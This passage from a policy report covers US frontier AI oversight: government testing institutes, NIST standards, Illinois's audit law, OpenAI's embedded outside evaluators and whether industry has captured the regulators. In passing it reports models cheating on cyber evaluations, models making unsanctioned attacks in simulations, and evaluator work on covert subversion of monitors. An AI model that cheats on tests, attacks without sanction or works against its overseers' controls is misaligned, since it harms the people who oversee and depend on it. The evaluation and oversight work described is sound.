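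The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had requested the records and sued for them. The government released 132 pages, which reveal the policy only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

### Shared standards

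A test of one model helps its developer, and a written standard can spread what testers have learned to every company, including those without a testing agreement.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the best-known American example. It is voluntary and applies to all kinds of AI. It groups risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out how people will use a system and what could go wrong), measure, and manage. It sets no capability threshold and no rule for when a developer should stop, so a company can follow it and still release a dangerous model.

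Legislators have given voluntary standards some legal force, partly through SB 53, which requires developers to explain how they use them. A Texas AI law in effect since January 2026 also gives a company a defence against penalties if it substantially follows NIST's guidance for generative AI and discovers its own violation through internal review.

NIST also runs a consortium, founded in 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits, which comments on drafts and helps develop tests. In October 2026, one of its task groups gave feedback on ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that AI agents are contained before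 they resume work, and notifying the government.

OpenAI had adopted much of this a month earlier. The Astra system card describes universal monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, and a pause on any work that did not yet meet the new safeguards. The resemblance suggests that a company's practice became part of a shared standard, but copying is not the only explanation. NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents in May, before the Hugging Face breach, and it based the ten practices partly on its existing guide to cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI's security staff would also have known. The federal text adds the step of telling the government, which a company's internal procedure need not include.

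Benchmarks can also pass from companies to government. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, is the first benchmark from a partnership between CAISI and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. It focuses on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale reports that it tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and that the best scored about 67 per cent. Scale keeps the questions from circulating so that developers can't train on them. CAISI, which has $10 million a year, might struggle to build such a benchmark alone. However, the government may end up using DualChem to test models from Meta, which has owned nearly half of Scale since 2025.

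CAISI's draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a dangerous task, has been open for public comment since 24 November, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced it. Companies had already been measuring uplift for years. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial in which 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates, worked on tasks related to biological threats with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. A common method would let outsiders compare such results between companies, which is difficult while each developer chooses its own tasks and volunteers.

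The Frontier Model Forum, a private body, does similar work without the state's authority. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes technical guidance on safety frameworks and testing. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Anthropic said it would share its approach to the nuclear filter through the Forum so that other developers could build their own. Competitors are more likely to discuss a weakness in a closed group, but the companies that follow the Forum's guidance also fund it.

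Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members also include charities, universities and news organisations. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes. In 2023 the Partnership published guidance on releasing general-purpose models, with recommendations that depend on how capable a model is and how openly its developer releases it.

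### Can an institute afford to offend?

An institute that depends on voluntary access to models has a reason to criticize developers gently. If it publishes a damaging result, the developer can submit its next model late, submit a weaker version, or submit nothing. The institute then loses its chance to warn the public and to get faults fixed privately. Even officials who care only about safety might therefore soften a public report to protect the access that lets them get faults fixed privately.

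Companies also gain from testing partnerships, which give them expertise they can't hire. Refusing would look bad when their rivals have agreed, and governments can retaliate, as the Pentagon did in March 2026 when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

If fear of losing access determined what institutes publish, AISI would mainly criticise developers that cannot deny it access, such as those whose models anyone can download. The table lists some of what AISI published between July and October 2026.

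| Finding | Date | Likely effect on AISI's partners |
|---|---|---|
| Leading open-weight models match the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier | July | Unwelcome, since the lead had been six to ten months for most of 2025 |
| Models cheated in all of AISI's cyber evaluations | July | Unwelcome |
| The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 trails leading American models in cyber ability (joint work with CAISI) | July | Welcome |
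| Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models | September | Unwelcome to OpenAI |
| An analysis of why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack during AISI's own testing | October | Unwelcome to Anthropic and to AISI |

AISI can publish results its partners would prefer not to see. It named OpenAI's newest model within four weeks of the model's release and contradicted the impression OpenAI had given. It has also published research on getting past the strongest safeguards companies use.

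Some results are harder to classify, because a high score is both a warning about a model and an advertisement for it. In spring 2026 AISI measured GPT-5.5 at 71.4 per cent on its hardest cyber tasks and Claude Mythos Preview at 68.6 per cent, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5's score was awkward for OpenAI mainly because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, a model of about the same ability.

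Outsiders cannot tell from the published record how many findings AISI softened or held back. The Astra result also appeared after the release, too late to affect OpenAI's decision to launch. A stricter test would compare AISI's private reports with its public ones.

CAISI's record looks worse. In a September 2025 evaluation, it criticised models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had given it no special access. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. It still issues general guidance, such as the incident practices and the draft on uplift, without criticising any company by name.

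Politics explains this silence better than fear of the companies does. AISI depends on many of the same developers and has continued to publish, although a foreign government has less hold over American companies than their own does. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But CAISI has no permanent head and no statute to protect it from political pressure. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That request came after the publications had stopped, so it cannot have caused the change by itself. Some people think that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more influence and funding, but those ties would also make it harder to publish a result that embarrasses him.

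A legal right to test models would reduce an institute's dependence on companies. The EU's AI Office has had this right since August 2026. However, a developer that hands over a model unwillingly is unlikely to offer help from the engineers who know how to test it well. CAISI would also need protection from its own government, such as a fixed term for its director and a requirement to publish its findings on a set schedule.

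## Outside auditors and private verification bodies

Private organisations also examine AI companies, either because a law requires the company to hire them or because the company invites them. They do three different jobs, all of which are often called auditing.

Fire safety in an office block involves the same three kinds of inspection. One inspector reads the log to see whether the owner held the drills that the fire plan requires. Another releases smoke to test the alarms. A third issues a certificate that the owner can show to a court after a fire. An owner with a full log and broken alarms would pass the first inspection and fail the second. The value of the certificate depends on what the third inspector checked.

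Illinois's SB 315 requires a check of the log. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four research groups mostly cover the alarms. California's SB 813 proposed certificates with legal force.

### The Illinois audit

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an outside audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A developer that doesn't get its yearly audit can face civil penalties.

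An early version of the Illinois bill set loose requirements for who could be an auditor. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, told a committee in May 2026 that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being one, according to the news company CNHI. Legislators then tightened the bill, and auditors must now have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They can have no financial interest in the developer beyond their fee, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

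The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict copying and require confidentiality. The auditor then writes a report, signed by the lead auditor, on whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The report explains any material departures and the reasons for them, recommends corrections, and assesses the developer's internal controls, which are its arrangements for noticing when staff miss a required step.

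The developer then has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted version online. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that a red team will spend two weeks attacking every new model before release. The auditor finds that four models got the full two weeks and the fifth got six days, and reports that departure along with the developer's explanation. But the developer could still pass on the other four models even if the red team was too inexperienced to find anything in two weeks. METR calls the audit procedural because the act does not direct the auditor to judge whether a model is safe.

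The annual procedural audit that Illinois will require still fills a gap in California's approach, which relies mostly on employees to report breaches. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move from making companies document their risk management to making them demonstrate that it works as intended. It compares the requirement with the audits that large online platforms must undergo under the EU's Digital Services Act.

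TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that Illinois would make private firms reach highly subjective judgements about safety. The objection is weaker against a procedural audit, but if a framework promises "adequate" safeguards, the auditor still has to decide what is adequate or take the developer's word for it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor paid by OpenAI would likewise have had to choose between two readings of a condition in OpenAI's framework.

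### Four groups inside OpenAI

Checking whether safeguards work requires a different kind of access. Until recently, outside groups usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and have access to its systems while models are still in training.

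In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it with "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company presented them as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which has an auditor clause.

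The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's text, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. "Subversion" here means a model covertly working against its developer's controls.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it | Selected models and intermediate versions, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour, approved staff | OpenAI agrees which models, periods and questions are open |
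| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest reinforcement learning run; possibly a second study of the monitors | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts of its behaviour, and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR had proposed; the second study's scope is not settled |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many past transcripts, safety documents | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
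| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), a second study planned for early 2027 would also cover how OpenAI uses test results to decide on releases.

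All four are looking at models or at the tests and monitors around them. None has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi notes, so they won't be doing the work of an Illinois auditor. Goodfire's role is also closer to a contractor's than an examiner's. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

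Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Those messages would show an evaluator which concerns were left out of formal reports.

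OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. For example, an approved engineer might tell Apollo that staff ignored a warning from the monitoring system. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a log entry, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't repeat what the engineer said.

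Employees may also be wary of talking. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. All three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, according to thezvi.

OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what it covers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements confirm most of the restrictions the article lists.

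Some of the terms for outside evaluators are better than earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for misuse, a confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish. In a three-week pilot in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each put one researcher inside OpenAI and found several weaknesses in its monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary, but could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

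Under the November agreements, Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when missing evidence affects a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will also publicly disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The summer pilot also showed that an evaluator whose visit ends with a report can't tell whether a safeguard works afterwards, and better publication terms won't change that. OpenAI reported that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

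### Anthropic's version

Anthropic had shared some internal material with METR before Amodei made his pledge. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and judged whether the company's redactions were justified. In a pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

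RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access as employees. If so, Anthropic went further than OpenAI has. The brief report does not give the length, scope or publication terms of that access, which determine how useful it is. An evaluator with full access but little freedom to publish may help the company a great deal without telling the public much.

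### Certificates with legal force

An independent verification organisation would do the third job. The idea owes much to a 2019 paper by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets". In their scheme, a government sets the results it wants, licenses private regulators, and requires each AI company to hire one. These regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the government's goals.

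SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in California in 2025, proposed a voluntary scheme in which private bodies designated by the Attorney General could certify a developer's models. In return, if a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as an affirmative defence. A developer that proved it held a valid certificate could defeat the claim even if the claimant had shown everything a negligence case normally requires.

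Legislators can give a certificate less force than that. They could create a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care until the injured person proves otherwise. Or they could leave certificates out of the law, and a developer could still offer one as evidence of care.

| Measure | What outsiders do | Legal benefit to the developer |
|---|---|---|
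| Illinois SB 315 | Audit compliance every year | None beyond meeting the duty and avoiding a penalty |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Certify models if the developer asks | A defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| California AB 1405 | Register with the state as AI auditors | None |
| OpenAI's agreements | Test models and safeguards | None |

AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would also let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A company's customers could use such a register to see who the auditors are, but it would not certify that any model is safe.

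According to Tam, Connecticut took a narrower approach, focused on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers. Several bipartisan bills in Congress include independent audits, but none has become law. Texas offers a defence to companies that follow NIST's guidance and doesn't require a private certifier.

### When the audited company pays

Financial auditors have faced conflicts of interest for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen would have put both fees at risk by refusing to approve Enron's accounts. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

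Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and it requires the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. A committee of the company's independent directors now hires the auditor, although the company still pays for the audit. The act also created a public board to inspect and discipline audit firms.

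Illinois has copied some of this. Its ban on other financial interests should rule out an arrangement like Andersen's, and an auditor can't earn a bonus for a clean report. But the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year, and the act's audit rules create no public body to inspect the auditors' work.

OpenAI's evaluators have their own rules on payment and conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo Research asks for a fair market fee, refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

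These rules mostly concern payments already made. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1 for overlooking evaluators who recently worked for the company or have a job offer from it, for letting an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and for being unable to address evaluators' fear of losing future access. That fear is the hardest of these problems to fix by contract, since even unpaid evaluators need the company to invite them back.

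Bak-Coleman's points are about what the rules permit, and a gap in a rule doesn't prove that anyone has exploited it. METR and Redwood publicly reported that OpenAI's monitoring had flaws, and OpenAI still invited METR back.

### Competition to be lenient

Another danger of certification is that a company that can choose its verifier may look for the most lenient one. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost it $500 million in damages, or $5 million a year on average. Safeguards costing $3 million a year would cut that risk by 70 per cent, saving the developer an average of $3.5 million a year in damages, so it has reason to buy them.

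Now suppose that a certificate would defeat four claims in five, reducing the developer's expected damages without safeguards to $1 million a year. A strict verifier requires the $3 million safeguards, which brings the developer's total expected cost to $3.3 million a year. A lenient verifier requires only $500,000 of paperwork, for a total of $1.5 million. The developer picks the lenient verifier and drops the safeguards, which it would have bought if no certificate were available.

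SB 813, AB 1405 and SB 315 address lenient auditing in different ways, but none stops a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Under SB 813, the Attorney General would decide which bodies could issue certificates. That works if the office can tell a strict verifier from a lenient one, which requires much of the expertise the state was hoping to hire. AB 1405 relied on complaints, but an outsider will rarely know that an audit was too lenient. SB 315 sets minimum qualifications and requires publication, so readers could at least compare auditors' reports over time.

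A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the firms that audited their pollution. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI regulator could assign auditors in the same way, but it would have fewer qualified firms to draw on, and repeating a study of a frontier model is much harder than checking a pollution reading.

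### No agreed test of safety

The Gujarat auditors had a legal limit and an instrument for measuring compliance with it, but frontier AI has no equivalent. SB 315 avoids this problem by covering only procedure. Under SB 813, each verifier would have proposed its own standard for the Attorney General to accept. Courts would then have had to honour certificates from bodies that might disagree about what "safe" means.

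The auditing standards that Illinois refers to are also more helpful on method than on substance. They cover gathering enough evidence and remaining independent, but they can't establish how hard a red team should try or how much evidence would show that a model isn't hiding an ability.

AI companies and their evaluators are writing much of the existing guidance on outside evaluation. In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which it hoped would inform the standards then emerging. In September it set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Eight days later Apollo published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes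 that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on the result.

Apollo's method makes the missing standard less of an obstacle, because an evaluator doesn't need to define safety before testing the claim that monitors cover every internal use of a model. The developer still decides which claims to make.

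## Telling regulatory capture from learning

Companies wrote the first frontier safety frameworks, lobbied over the laws that followed, and now help write the standards for their own evaluators. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry steers regulation toward its own interest and away from the public's. But influence alone doesn't show capture, because a conscientious legislator who knew little about frontier AI would also have begun by asking the companies how they test their models.

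### What has to be shown

The economist George Stigler made the best-known argument for regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that an industry acquires regulation, and that governments design and operate it mainly for the industry's benefit. A typical benefit is protection from competitors, for instance through a licence that new firms struggle to get. He also held that researchers should infer a rule's purpose from who gains by it, rather than from what legislators said it was for.

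Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this inference is too easy. Every rule leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. They give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in 1892 advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission was, or could become, "of great use to the railroads". His letter shows only that one lawyer expected capture, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that capture occurred.

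In Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show that:

1. the rules moved toward what the industry wanted;
2. this took them away from the public interest, which the accuser must define clearly enough for others to dispute;
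3. the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. They call it weak if the industry has reduced the benefit of a rule but the public still gains from the rule. Stigler's followers often treated any capture as a reason to deregulate, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

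Learning can produce the same rule as capture. Officials learn from an industry when they adopt its practice because it works, or because nobody else knows enough to propose an alternative. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who in AI often work for dominant companies with a stake in the answer. The reasons for a rule change and its timing help to separate learning from capture. Officials who have learned something can usually point to evidence, and will sometimes change a rule against the companies' wishes. Captured officials tend to change a rule after an objection, without any new evidence about whether the rule would work.

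### Three clauses that did not survive

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have done much more than hold companies to their own policies. Before starting to train a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut it down, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's successor. The text of *SB 1047* would also have required a yearly outside audit and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The table compares these three clauses with the laws California and New York later enacted.

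| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, passed September 2025 | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Developer discloses whether it has this ability | Dropped | Never included |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | From 2030 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Included | Not included | Not included | Dropped before signing |

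The shutdown duty was one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, and CSIS notes that EU legislators never considered going so far. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it covered only models that a company directly controls, so it was narrower than critics sometimes implied. The veto kept the duty from becoming law. An Assembly committee replaced it with a disclosure requirement in July 2025, but that was removed by September.

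The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed an amendment adding audits from 2028, and legislators then moved the date up to 2026, against the companies' wishes. After the veto, the same committee added audits to SB 53, but starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed them in the amendments of 5 September 2025. In New York, the first version of RAISE included outside evaluation, which met what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

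SB 53 never included a ban on releasing dangerous models. New York's legislature passed one in June 2025 as part of RAISE, but Governor Kathy Hochul had the text rewritten to follow SB 53, and the new version left out the ban.

Legislators made other changes to SB 53 that summer, most of them in the companies' favour. In July the bill counted helping with a cyberattack as a dangerous capability, but by September it covered only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Legislators also removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to update which developers the law covers. One change broadened the bill instead, by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

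### Where the companies stood

The table shows the public positions of five large developers, based mainly on the Future of Life Institute's record up to mid-2025 and its November 2025 update.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal preemption of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Endorsed | Opposed in 2025, though it would prefer a federal standard |
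| Google | Opposed | None of its own; its trade group TechNet opposed the bill unless amended | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | None while the bill was pending | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | None declared, but it urged California to align with federal and global rules | Supported |
| xAI | Its head, Elon Musk, supported it | None | None |

Companies objected to some of the clauses in SB 1047 that were later dropped. OpenAI argued that requirements such as third-party evaluation and incident reporting would hinder innovation. Google objected to pre-release evaluations and state oversight, and Meta objected to pre-release risk assessments. Anthropic persuaded legislators to soften parts of the bill before cautiously supporting it.

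Companies also work through trade groups, which can oppose a bill while their members stay silent. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it. In New York, CCIA and Tech:NYC, which both have ties to Google and Meta, urged Hochul to veto RAISE.

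A company's public position can differ from what it lobbies for. In 2023 OpenAI publicly called for governments to license powerful models. The same year, it lobbied EU officials to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict duties unless someone adapted them for a specific use.

### How companies exert influence

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts which channels matter most. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mainly with people from American government, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table lists the channels the experts mentioned most often.

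| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Framing regulation as a threat to the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories, or supplying computing power they can't afford |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to well-known executives |
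| Influence on the media | 7 | Not given |

Agenda-setting bears most directly on the frontier laws. One interviewee said that voluntary measures, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments, in effect set the agenda for regulation. That would help explain why legislators started from company frameworks rather than, say, a licensing scheme. But that choice is also consistent with learning, since the company frameworks may have been the best templates available. Wei and colleagues note that such self-regulation can be beneficial.

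Most interviewees did not believe companies had captured American AI policy. They spoke before the SB 1047 veto and before any state had a frontier AI law, so their answers are better evidence about how companies try to influence policy than about whether they succeed.

Companies put more effort into lobbying than their critics can. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Senior members of the European Commission held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry.

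AI companies and investors have since begun spending on elections. In August 2025, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). It had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into committees of its own. Leading the Future's first target, chosen in November, was Alex Bores, who had sponsored RAISE in the New York Assembly. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

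Legislators narrowed SB 53 less than two weeks after Leading the Future's launch, and Hochul signed the weakened RAISE Act a month after the group named Bores as a target. Fear of the group's spending may have played a part, but the timing doesn't prove it, because negotiations over both bills had been going on for months.

Written comments to federal agencies seem a less likely route to capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can check. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments about 40 proposed rules and requests for information, and checked its accuracy against hand-labelled comments. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups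 cited more research and legal sources. This agrees with the interviews by Wei and colleagues, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. Neither result is much evidence about private meetings, and the comments went to federal agencies, not to the state legislators who wrote the frontier laws.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage of major AI events for methods of corporate influence and identified 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The study can show that AI companies use techniques familiar from the tobacco and oil industries, but establishing capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense would also require connecting a technique to a particular rule change.

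### Do safety rules shut out competitors?

The kind of capture Stigler described would make the rules stricter, because established companies would support expensive duties that they could afford and newcomers could not. Critics have often accused AI safety laws of this, although Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some critics, such as Andreessen Horowitz, when the accusation serves the critics' own interests.

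The thresholds in the state laws do not fit the charge of regulatory capture well, because they exempt start-ups from most or all of the duties. The Assembly committee first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups. Legislators then raised it to $500 million as one of several changes meant to satisfy opponents. Established companies seeking protection would have wanted to keep the threshold low, so that more of their rivals had to comply.

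The argument is stronger for a company that has just become large. If complying costs $5 million a year regardless of size, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.025 per cent for one earning $20 billion. As a share of revenue, the smaller company's burden is 40 times heavier. Even so, $5 million is only 0.5 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion training run, and the price of computing power keeps out far more newcomers than the cost of complying does. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers for this reason.

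The charge of regulatory capture has more support in Europe, because the AI Act has no revenue threshold to exempt small companies. A licensing scheme like the one OpenAI favoured in 2023 would be an even higher barrier, because a newcomer could not operate without permission and its established rivals could lobby to make permission hard to get.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed using regulation to affect competition.

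### Applying the test

On all three clauses, SB 53 ended up closer to what SB 1047's opponents wanted, if SB 1047 is taken as the starting point. California had no frontier AI law before 2025, and compared with that, SB 53 moved away from what the companies opposed to any state law wanted. But both houses had passed SB 1047, so it is a reasonable measure of what legislators would have chosen without a veto.

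Companies also disagreed with one another. Musk backed a bill that contained all three clauses, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Their disagreement doesn't rule out capture, since some companies can get their way over the objections of others. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weaker evidence of a wish for strict rules, because the law relies on disclosure, as did the framework Anthropic had proposed to legislators.

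It is harder to say whether the changes hurt the public. The interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 goals for AI regulation. Almost all of the interviewees wanted to prevent harm, but some also wanted innovation or legal certainty. A ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" risk might prevent a disaster, but it might also keep useful models off the market, because nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to know which models to ban.

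Audits can be judged against a better standard, the advice of California's expert working group, which recommended third-party assessment in June 2025. The committee wrote the audit clause to carry out that advice. When legislators removed the clause, they moved away from a view of the public interest that experts outside the companies had published three months earlier. The group's main recommendations did not include a shutdown duty or a ban on release.

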